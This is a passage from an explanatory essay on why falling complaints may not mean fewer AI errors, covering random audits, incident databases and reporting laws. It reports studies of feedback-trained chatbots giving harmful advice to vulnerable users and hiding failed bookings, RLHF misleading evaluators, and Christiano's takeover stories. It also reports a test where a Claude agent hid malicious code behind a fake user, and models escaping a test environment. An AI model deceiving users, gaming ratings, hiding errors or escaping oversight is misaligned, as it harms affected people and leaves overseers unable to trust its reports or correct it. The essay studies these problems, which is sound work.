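- People undecided about doing something harmful asked for advice.
- Users with strong political opinions asked about politics.

When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and agreed with extreme political views.

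Not everyone in therapy would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who did. They gave some users a background suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and made the others independent. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and gave them that encouragement, while giving the rest appropriate advice. It did so even without being told outright that these users were gullible.

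An example shows why so few people were enough. Suppose that, out of 1,000 users, 20 press thumbs-up only when the chatbot encourages a harmful plan, and 980 press it only when the advice is sound. A chatbot gets 980 thumbs-up if it gives everyone sound advice and 20 if it gives everyone harmful advice. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can give harmful advice only to the 20 and get all 1,000. Its approval rate then rises from 98% to 100%, which the developer would see as a small, welcome improvement.

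Williams and colleagues then tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, so a developer might have believed the problem was shrinking.

Their other safeguard was a separate model that removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, though no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A traveller would discover a false booking at the airport, but might never realise that the chatbot had discouraged the trip to hide an error.

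Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the difference in scores disappeared, presumably because few test questions seemed to come from a vulnerable user. Another language model could spot blatant cases when it read conversations like those used in training, but it was less reliable with subtle ones.

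### Limits of the experiment and later evidence

All the users in these experiments were simulated. The researchers instructed them to reward harmful answers in certain situations, and acknowledged that the setting in which users asked for advice was unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training can do if some users behave this way, but not how many do. The models were also small by current standards. The problem appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models too, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to Llama.

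Experiments with real people would have been expensive, and perhaps unethical in these settings. In a separate study from around the same time, real evaluators became more likely to accept a model's wrong answers after it was trained on human feedback. Williams and colleagues expected the danger to be greater with ratings from users than from paid evaluators, because a chatbot usually has no information about a paid evaluator but may have a lot about a user.

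User ratings probably helped push GPT-4o towards flattery in one of its updates. But OpenAI's explanation does not suggest that the model picked out vulnerable people, and flattery aimed at everybody is much easier to expose than flattery aimed at a few. If only 2% of users had been flattered, most people who tried to reproduce those users' screenshots would have got a sensible answer.

Sharma and colleagues later studied more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a language model to look for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, let Claude make moral judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

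People gave lower ratings when they recognised that something had gone wrong. The approval rate was well below average in conversations with signs that somebody had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, such as by sending a message it had drafted. Many of these people expressed regret. But approval was above average when somebody seemed to have adopted a false belief. Most of these people still held the belief, so they didn't know there was a mistake to report.

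These figures can't show that people preferred the risky answers, because people saw no safer ones to compare. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down also applied to a whole conversation, and the model that classified the conversations made mistakes. Severe risk of distorted beliefs was rare in ordinary use, appearing in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million.

The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. One possible reason is that as Claude improves, fewer people give negative ratings for simple failures, so risky conversations may make up a larger share of rated conversations even if they are no more common overall.

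A reward model doesn't necessarily reproduce these preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a person's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which answers the reward model scored highest. If its scores had matched users' apparent preference for the risky answers, the proportion of risky answers among the top-scoring ones should have risen as it scored more answers per prompt. The proportion hardly changed in either direction, so the reward model neither encouraged the behaviour much nor discouraged it.

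Sharma and colleagues recommend training that considers how people fare in the long run. Asking users to rate advice again a month later might uncover more regrets, though not among those who still believe what the chatbot told them.

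## Ways to find errors without waiting for complaints

The simplest form of police patrol is to check randomly chosen decisions, which can show an operator errors that nobody has noticed.

### Random audits

In the opening example, group B received 20,000 decisions, 1,000 of them wrong, and the operator heard about one complaint. If the operator checked a random 300 of those decisions, it would expect to find 15 errors. The chance of finding fewer than five, the number that triggered an investigation, would be less than 0.1%.

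An audit of 300 decisions about group A would also find about 15 errors, so the operator could see that it was failing both groups equally. But the operator learned of about 45 errors in A from complaints, three times as many. Each error has a 1.5% chance of being included in the audit, whichever group it affects, whereas complaints reveal about 4.5% of the errors in A and 0.12% of those in B. Audits therefore add most where people rarely complain or are rarely listened to. An operator that closed its complaints desk to pay for an audit would learn of fewer errors in A.

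Suppose all 300 decisions turn out to be correct. The error rate could still be nearly 1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no errors in 300 cases is about 5% (0.99^300). That could mean almost 200 wrong decisions out of 20,000. As a rough rule, when a sample of n cases contains no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3/n. Showing that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is wrong would take about 30,000 cases with no errors, more than B has.

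Random audits are poor at finding rare but severe errors. If a chatbot encourages something dangerous in 100 of a million conversations, an audit of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one of them. An auditor may learn more from a single well-documented complaint. A general sample also includes few cases from small groups. If 1% of claimants live in one region, about three of the 300 cases will come from there, so the auditor has to sample that region separately and needs some reason to think of doing so.

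The time needed to check decisions depends mostly on how hard it is to tell whether they were right. Checking a traffic camera's reading against the photograph might take two minutes, or ten hours for 300 cases. Checking a Robodebt calculation meant getting old pay records from employers. If that took ten hours a case, 300 cases would take 3,000 hours, well over a year's work for one person. When a lender refuses a loan, nobody can find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

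Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter more when errors are uncommon. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the 15 errors in B's sample and wrongly faults 5% of the 285 correct decisions. The reviewer would report about 26 errors, more than half of them false. A second reviewer could recheck the reported errors, at extra cost, but would also have to recheck some of the approved decisions to look for the three errors the first reviewer missed.

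### Street defects found by residents and by cameras

Patrols and complaints can also find different kinds of problems. Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems* compares two records of the streets in Jamaica Plain, a Boston neighbourhood. One is a set of 187,408 reports residents made to the city's 311 service over 14 years. The other is a single survey by the company Cyvl, which used cameras, laser measurements and AI to detect 4,856 pavement defects.

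Only 79 of 1,000 sampled reports from residents were within 50 metres of a detected defect, and 99% of the detected defects had no resident's report nearby.

These percentages probably exaggerate the disagreement. Many reports concerned parking or rubbish, which a pavement survey doesn't look for, and a pothole the city filled years ago would not appear in a recent scan. The numbers are also odd. Jamaica Plain covers about 4.5 square miles, so if the defects were spread evenly, about three would lie within 50 metres of any point and nearly every report would have a match by chance. Either the defects were clustered in a few places or the matching had some further condition. The 99% figure presumably counts only the 1,000 sampled reports, since an average point would have more than 100 reports from the full set within 50 metres.

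The kinds of problem each method recorded are better evidence that the two complement each other. About 64% of the detections were cracks, which engineers treat as a sign of future damage but residents seldom report. Residents filed 5,790 reports about signs, and a missing stop sign can be much more urgent than a crack.

The survey also applied the same criteria in every area it covered, while reports depend on who uses the reporting system. After Boston launched a new 311 app in 2015, requests from Jamaica Plain rose by 234.5%, compared with 82.3% across the city. Data-Smart City Solutions attributes the difference to the neighbourhood's younger, more educated and more tech-savvy population, but didn't test this explanation.

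### A test for groups that report too often

One person refused a mortgage can't tell whether the refusal was a fluke or part of a pattern, but many such people's reports together might show it. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a test that compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system affects. It flags a group when

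share of reports > β × share of population,

where β is a number the operator chooses. With β set to 2, a group that makes up 10% of applicants is flagged if the evidence shows that it supplies more than 20% of the reports.

An operator would want to check after every report, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. One version of the test deals with this by treating each report as a bet, starting with $1 on every group. For the group above, the largest bet the test allows multiplies the money by 1.8 when a report comes from a member and by 0.8 when it doesn't. If members supply 20% of the reports, the bet breaks even on average, since 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. If they supply half, the money grows by about 20% per report.

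The operator flags a group once its money passes the number of groups divided by the acceptable chance of any false alarm. For 29 groups and a 10% chance, the limit is $290, which a group supplying half the reports would reach after about 31 reports. (The real test adjusts the size of the bets as it goes along.)

A group can be over-represented among reports without being harmed more often, because some groups report more readily. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that a group files at most b times as many reports per harmed person as the population does on average. Under that assumption, a flagged group's risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, the group is at least 40% more likely than average to suffer harm.

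The operator can't tell from the reports whether b is right. In the opening example, A makes up half the population but supplies 97% of the complaints the operator receives, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.95. An operator that assumed b was 1.25 would conclude that A's error rate was more than 50% above average, although both groups have the same rate, and it would never flag B. Independent estimates of how readily people report, such as Raval's weights or the duplicate 311 reports in New York, could help the operator choose a safer value of b, but only if those estimates cover the same kind of harm.

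The researchers tried the test on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from a US government database that accepts them from patients, health workers and manufacturers. With β at 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Researchers eventually used more data to confirm that young men were at higher risk. The comparison benefits from hindsight, because someone running the test in early 2021 would first have needed a reason to look at myocarditis, which doctors' accounts of individual patients provided.

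The other trial used mortgage applications from 2019, in which journalists had already found racial disparities. Nobody had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated them. They looked for groups that were often refused despite healthy debt-to-income ratios. With β at 1.2, the betting version flagged its first group after about 400 to 640 reports on average. That group's true rate of such refusals was about 1.65 to 1.7 times the average. This held even when the people with the healthiest finances were the least likely to report.

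That is encouraging, but the simulated applicants' willingness to report depended only on their finances. The trial didn't include a group that stayed silent because it distrusted the bank, which would be closer to what Raval found among fraud victims. The test will also generally flag the larger of two groups first if the system harms both to the same extent.

### Collecting reports about one system

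A test like this needs a steady supply of reports about the same system. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), a proposal first made in 2025, describes how an organisation could collect them. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, the organisation combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. People don't have to use the system to report on it, so the scheme could include someone like Brian Hood, or someone whose partner has become deluded after weeks of talking to a chatbot.

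The organisation could be the developer, a customer or an outsider. A hospital that uses AI to write up doctors' appointments could ask clinicians to report errors, and might find that the software often makes mistakes when patients have to take medicine on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its staff and press the developer for a fix. A developer can change the system directly but may ignore the results, whereas an outside group has less information and has to rely on publicity or legal pressure.

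Dai and colleagues contrast the vaccine database, which officials search for unusual patterns, with the CFPB's complaints system, which mainly sends each complaint to the company concerned. They know of no enforcement or legislation that came from insights in the CFPB's database. This probably understates the database's influence, since complaints about disputed charges seem to have helped prompt the Apple Card investigation. The contrast is still useful because a bank can answer 1,000 complaints individually without anyone investigating why it received so many.

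Dai and colleagues also argue that social media sometimes combines reports informally, as it did when users posted examples of ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives with severe delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI responded less decisively. The delusions were probably harder to fix than a single bad update, but the researchers suspect that Reddit was also less effective than Twitter at combining reports into a clear pattern.

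Collecting reports doesn't guarantee a correction either. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, gathered examples of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible, and that people in non-English-speaking countries were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm.

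### Twitter's image-cropping tool

Twitter made a change after its users pooled their evidence. From 2018, it cropped photographs for its timeline using software that predicted which part of a picture people would look at first and centred the crop there.

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how a user posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague in September 2020 and noticed that the preview showed only him. He swapped their positions and got the same result. Thousands of people then ran their own tests. One placed the white senator Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When someone suggested that the software might be responding to McConnell's red tie, another test was run with the ties swapped, and the preview still showed McConnell.

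Twitter had tested the tool for bias before using it. Its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* said that the analyses hadn't shown racial or gender bias, and that Twitter had made 200 comparisons for each pair of demographic groups. With 200 comparisons, chance alone can move the result seven percentage points from an even split, so the test could have missed a modest bias.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) describes a larger analysis that did find bias, with a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people and an 8% difference in favour of women over men. Users had been right about race, though the striking examples they shared made the bias look much stronger than it was. Some had also complained that the software favoured men over women, but on average it favoured women.

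By May 2021, Twitter had stopped using the software to crop standard photographs in its phone apps. This systemic correction helped everyone who posted such a picture, including people who had never heard of the argument. It also removed any bias that neither users nor the company had thought to test for.

In January 2019, a researcher had already pointed out that the same tool cropped the women's heads out of a news site's picture of two men and two women. Few people joined in, and Twitter didn't change anything. Shen and colleagues note that the people who started the 2019 and 2020 campaigns had similarly large followings, so audience size doesn't explain the difference. They suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement may have made people more alert to racial bias in 2020, and that users could more easily copy and vary the later tests.

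Twitter eventually investigated the 2019 complaint too and found no evidence that the tool systematically focused on women's bodies. In about three of every 100 pictures, the crop centred on something other than the head, such as the number on a sports shirt. But even if none of the crops in a sample of 100 pictures of women focused on their bodies, the true rate could still be almost 3%, which could affect many people on a site as large as Twitter.

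Publicity was also a poor guide to whether complaints about other sites were true. Small business owners suspected Yelp of hiding their good reviews when they refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums and attracted wide publicity, but never proved it. Guests on Booking.com, who couldn't talk to one another on the site, found that a hotel given the worst possible marks still scored 2.5 out of 10. They were right and got little publicity, but the company eventually lowered the minimum to 1.

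### What AI incident databases include

Several organisations keep public records of harm from AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examined two of the best known. At the time, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. Both rely mainly on news reports. Just 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions to the AI Incident Database, mostly after coming across an article.

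An incident enters such a database only if somebody detects the harm, recognises AI as the cause, makes a record and reports it. Whoever runs the database must then find the report and judge that it fits. These steps are much like those between harm and complaint. Mengesha and colleagues think that sudden, dramatic harm to a well-resourced, English-speaking person is the most likely to be recorded. Such a database would probably include a chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media, but probably not a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, especially if no victim could afford to sue.

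The number of entries can also mislead people about trends. The researchers looked at conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, the researchers estimated that the number of such conversations rose by about two-thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million.

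In the same period, the number of conversations in which people sought this support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60% to about a third. Chatbots seem to have become safer per conversation while the total number of bad responses grew, and nobody could have worked out either trend by counting news stories. These estimates are rough because they assume other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, and a bad response doesn't always lead to injury.

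### Legal duties to report

Developers could fill some of these gaps from their own records. But without a legal duty, they have little incentive to publicise failures that could damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits, as Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents specifically as of May 2026.

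| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and organisations using the systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the models | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | In force |
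| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Similar incidents | Starts in January 2027 |

The EU's high-risk category includes many of the systems that ordinary people might complain about. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or denies people loans. But Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has delayed the main deadline for such systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. A lender's faulty scoring software is therefore unlikely to lead to a compulsory report before then.

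Article 85 of the Act also lets anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken its rules complain directly to a national authority. Like most of the Act, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But a rejected borrower will have few rules to cite until the high-risk duties begin, and would still have to suspect that the software was at fault.

The reporting duty for general-purpose models has already led to at least one report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI told the AI Office as well as the public, and argues that the law covered this incident but may not cover future ones. By late November, the Commission had questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about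 safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Before California passed SB 53 in September 2025, experts convened at the governor's request recommended a broader system for reporting harm from AI models already in use. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, and that existing regulators could often act on reports of harm. SB 53 covers a much smaller set of events. For instance, based on what is publicly known, it would not clearly have required a report about the update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

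Under both the EU and California laws, a company generally has 15 days to report an incident, counted from when it discovers or becomes aware of it, so someone has to notice the incident first. A developer's security team may well notice a break-in, but a lender may not know that its software wrongly rejects careful borrowers. If the lender waits for them to complain, it will report only the errors that complaints already reveal. SB 53 also gives the public a way to report incidents, but members of the public are rarely in a position to see a model escape from a laboratory's test.

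Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a patrol, because it will oblige providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform in use. But Mengesha and colleagues found that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data, so a provider might choose a random audit or mostly count complaints. The Act also doesn't require authorities to combine or publish incident reports, so if lenders in five countries each reported one strange rejection, nobody would have to compare the reports.

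## What this implies for overseeing more capable AI

Errors will get harder to notice if people give AI systems work that they can't check themselves. A developer whose complaints fall after an update would like to conclude that its model now makes fewer mistakes, but there is an argument against doing so:

1. Developers and regulators learn of many failures from the people affected.
2. People complain only about harm that they notice and can attribute to the system.
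3. As AI does harder work, users can judge less of it.
4. Training or managing a system to reduce complaints rewards hiding errors, or moving them to people who won't complain, as well as removing them.

If all four premises are true, fewer complaints may not mean fewer errors. In a hypothetical example, an AI assistant prepares 1,000 tax returns a month and makes 100 errors. Clients could notice 60 of these, and they complain about one in five of those 60. After an update, complaints fall by half, which could happen for several reasons.

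| Situation | Errors | Errors a client could notice and would mind | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 100 | 60 | 12 |
| The assistant makes half as many errors of every kind | 50 | 30 | 6 |
| Half of the noticeable errors become hard to spot | 100 | 30 | 6 |
| Half of the noticeable errors now cost a client's former spouse money instead | 100 | 30 | 6 |

The developer receives six complaints in all three cases. An update could even make the assistant worse while complaints fall. If the update replaced 40 noticeable errors with 80 hidden ones, there would be 140 errors and four complaints.

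The cases so far suggest that operators learn of many failures from the people affected. OpenAI reversed its flattering GPT-4o update after users complained, and Claude's users reported faults that Anthropic's tests had missed. It is close to true by definition that people complain only about harm they notice and can trace to its cause, although someone else may notice it for them, as the legal advocate Steve Gray did in Michigan. The claims about harder work and about training are more open to dispute.

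### Work that users can't judge

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that an assistant is unreliable. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

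When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, the unhelpful chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. The researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive in this case, so four wrong answers in a row had not made people more suspicious.

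The questions were unusually hard to judge, since the researchers had picked ones that people tend to get wrong. A separate group of students got 47% right, about what guessing would give. Someone asking about their own job would probably notice more mistakes. People also often find out the answer later, such as when a program crashes or a hotel has no record of a booking. But someone who gets bad advice about a pension may not find out for 20 years.

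Some difficult work is easy to judge. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, however difficult the proof was to find. The claim that users can judge less of an AI's work as it gets harder therefore applies mainly to tasks without an easy and reliable check, such as giving medical advice or writing a long report on a company's finances.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of feedback training, does when the work is hard to judge. They used two models that were small even for 2024. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The other wrote programs, and ten engineering or computing students had ten minutes to read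 and test each one. Evaluators in both groups earned more for correct judgements.

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because they had found people usually relied on a few simple tests. They then compared evaluators' judgements on 250 questions per task before and after training.

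| Task and source of reward | Rise in share of outputs approved | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, based on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, based on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, based on two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After training, the reading model was better at inventing convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. Its programs were also harder to read. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

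Later work undermined much of this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first posted in December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages very short during training. In roughly 86% to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

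Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the two reading set-ups and used a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment, in which the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They still consider the underlying risk plausible. One of them, Micah Carroll, had worked with Williams on the experiments with simulated users.

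The original percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. The corrected experiment does suggest that feedback training can make a model more accurate when the model has the information it needs and the judge can check the answer. The original study's first author told the critics that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Many chatbot users are in that position, such as a patient asking about a scan they can't read. But if the model has the scan, answering correctly may still be easier than bluffing.

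### What pressure to reduce complaints can do

Prendergast found that police officers in Los Angeles responded to pressure from complaints by doing less, which helped them avoid investigation. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises his later study of the same department, which began investigating every complaint against an officer in 1998. By 2002, the number of arrests per crime had fallen by 40%. In November of that year the department let commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous, and by 2006 the arrest rate had returned to its 1998 level. The rate at the county Sheriff's Department hardly changed over the same period.

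Officers seem to have avoided people who might complain about them and so harmed crime victims, who had little say in the complaints process. Homicides in the department's area rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002 but did not change in the Sheriff's area, though other differences between the areas may have contributed. This supports the claim that pressure from complaints can shift harm to other people. It doesn't show that such pressure makes a harmful system look good, because complaints against officers more than doubled in 1998 and stayed high.

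Paul Christiano, who helped invent feedback training, made a more general version of this argument in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He argued that trial and error is much better at achieving what people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, than what they really want, such as less crime. AI would widen this gap by trying far more strategies than people can. In one of his examples, automated law enforcement reduces complaints and makes people feel safer, but eventually does so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

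Christiano expected people to correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures and banning obvious abuses. He thought this work would eventually become too complex for people, and they would have to automate it with systems that also aimed at something easy to measure.

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how this might happen. In the story, people can no longer understand what automated factories and investment funds are doing, so they judge both by results. Early failures are easy to correct. When an AI adviser puts a client's money into a fraudulent fund, its developers train it to avoid anything that people would later recognise as fraud. When a factory colludes with its auditors, people audit the auditors and add cameras.

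These corrections work, and life gets better for years. But AI systems now build and run the cameras, audits and communications, and their goal is for nobody to ever report a problem. At the end of the story, the systems seize control of the sensors and leave no trace of it in any report people see.

Neither essay contains data, and Christiano did not present the 2021 story as his main prediction. He wrote that it assumed a harder technical problem, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expected. In a discussion below the 2019 essay, he said he thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. But there is some experimental evidence for the basic mechanism. When Williams and colleagues stopped the booking chatbot from lying, it learned to talk travellers out of their trips instead.

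By November 2026 Christiano was much more worried. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a Forbes Australia report on lectures in Toronto, quotes his view that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for being helpful, and that models are learning to game the grading. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, he said that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also doubted that companies and governments assessed risk well enough to notice when things started to go wrong.

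His example in Toronto came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude submitted malicious code to a real software project to complete its task. It hid what it had done from the project's maintainer and used a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

This is weak evidence about what feedback training does, because it was only one test and the agent was trying to complete a task rather than win good ratings from users. But it shows a model manipulating the information a person would use to decide whether something was wrong. The agent made up a satisfied user when dealing with a software maintainer, and an agent could mislead the people who handle complaints in the same way.

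In ordinary use, people can rate a less accurate model higher even without any such plotting. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had nearly 400 people each use one of four versions of the same chatbot to discuss politics or get feedback on emails. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy first got 81.9% right, the ordinary version got 59.6%, and a version told to flatter users as much as possible got 8.7%. People found the most accurate version less satisfying and less respectful than the other three.

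A developer that chose between these versions by user satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate one. But people didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary chatbot, so the ratings gave no reason to add more flattery. Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails or in how often people changed their opinions.

### People who have no feedback button

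The software maintainer in the UK test wasn't using Claude, so they had no answer to rate. More people will be in this position as AI agents send emails, negotiate prices and screen applicants for their users. The people these agents deal with may not know that they are dealing with AI, let alone which company made it. Even an independent reporting scheme like the one Dai and colleagues proposed can't collect reports from people who don't know that an AI system harmed them.

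Users may also like an answer because it benefits them by harming someone else. If an agent gets its user a refund by lying to a small shop, the user presses thumbs-up, but the shop can't give feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users in two public collections of chatbot conversations often praised a model for going along with requests it should have refused. Many of these users were trying to get round the model's safeguards, and training on that praise without other checks would reward the model for helping them.

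Even users who have a feedback button may not think to press it when something serious happens. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes tests in which people imagined different problems with a chatbot. They readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful answers. When an answer seemed potentially harmful, some people ignored the thumbs, which they thought were only for voting, and looked for a way to report the problem or contact support. Adding a flag beside the thumbs didn't work well, because some people were confused about how it differed from thumbs-down.

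### Harm that nobody can reverse

Complaints come after the harm, so if a fault harms 500 people a day and the developer takes 20 days to fix it, 10,000 people are harmed first. This may be acceptable when the harm is an overcharge, because the company can repay it. When the harm is irreversible, complaints can only help prevent it from happening to other people. The Australian government could repay the money it collected through Robodebt, but it could not reverse the deaths of people it had pursued.

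Some failures might leave no chance to fix the problem for the next person. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating so much work to AI systems that they had no other way of getting it done. If the systems then behaved badly, people would want to reverse the change, but the systems would be powerful enough to stop them. Complaints would not lead to a fix in this case, because nobody would have the power to act on them.

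Complaints could still help prevent such a failure if smaller versions of it came first. An agent that deceives one shopkeeper is a warning about what a more capable agent might do. But Christiano pointed out in his 2019 essay that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may get no medium-sized warnings before a very large failure. Small errors are still worth correcting, but developers have reason to keep records of the complaints they have resolved and look for a common cause, because a narrow patch can stop the complaints without removing the underlying danger.

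### Four objections

**AI can help people notice errors and complain about them.** This weakens the claims that people miss harm (premise 2) and that users can judge less of harder work (premise 3). People in the experiment by Jones and colleagues relied on the bad chatbot much less once they saw the right answers, and a second AI system could often supply those. For example, it could point out that a contract is missing a clause, and the user could check this without being a lawyer. Chatbots also seem to make complaints more successful, according to the research on financial complaints.

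The checker has to be reliable, though, and it may share the first system's mistakes. Wen and colleagues noted that researchers had tried using AI to criticise answers, write tests and debate with other models, but that most had not measured whether this helped people catch subtle, misleading errors. In Christiano's 2021 story, some AI auditors always report that everything is fine, while others, trained to be sceptical, always report a danger they can't explain. People have no way to decide which to believe. If a checker can show today's users the line that is wrong, they do have a way to decide.

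**With a billion users, somebody will notice a fault.** Most people's inability to judge an answer (premise 3) matters less if a few experts use the same system. Suppose a fault affects 100,000 conversations and only one in 10,000 leads to a useful report. The developer can then expect ten reports, and the chance of getting none is about 0.005%. Users have already found faults that tests missed, as programmers using Claude Code did in 2026.

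This is a strong argument for using complaints to discover faults, but not for using them to measure how common errors are. Ten good reports may be enough to find a bug, but a fall from 12,000 complaints to 6,000 could mean either that errors have halved or that people are half as likely to notice them. Large numbers of users also don't help when none of the people affected by an error can recognise it.

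Premise 1 matters less if developers also look for errors using evaluations, automated review of conversations and outside testers. The UK institute's test exposed the Claude agent's deception without a complaint. The automated review by Sharma and colleagues could flag risky conversations that no user had rated. Because these methods don't depend on complaints, they can help a developer tell whether a fall in complaints reflects a real improvement.

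This is probably the best of the four objections, though each method has limits. OpenAI's tests failed to stop the GPT-4o update. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can notice that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Reviewing real conversations partly avoids this problem, but the reviewer may misjudge them, and privacy rules may restrict what it can read. According to Patel, Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He does not think any single current method has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

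**A widespread failure will usually hurt someone with an audience.** If 1% of users can reach the press or a large following, and a fault hits 1,000 users at random, the chance that it misses everyone in that group is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, reached prominent critics within days. This weakens the claim that a system can reduce complaints by moving errors to people who won't complain (premise 4), because a large, random fault would be hard to keep away from everyone who might.

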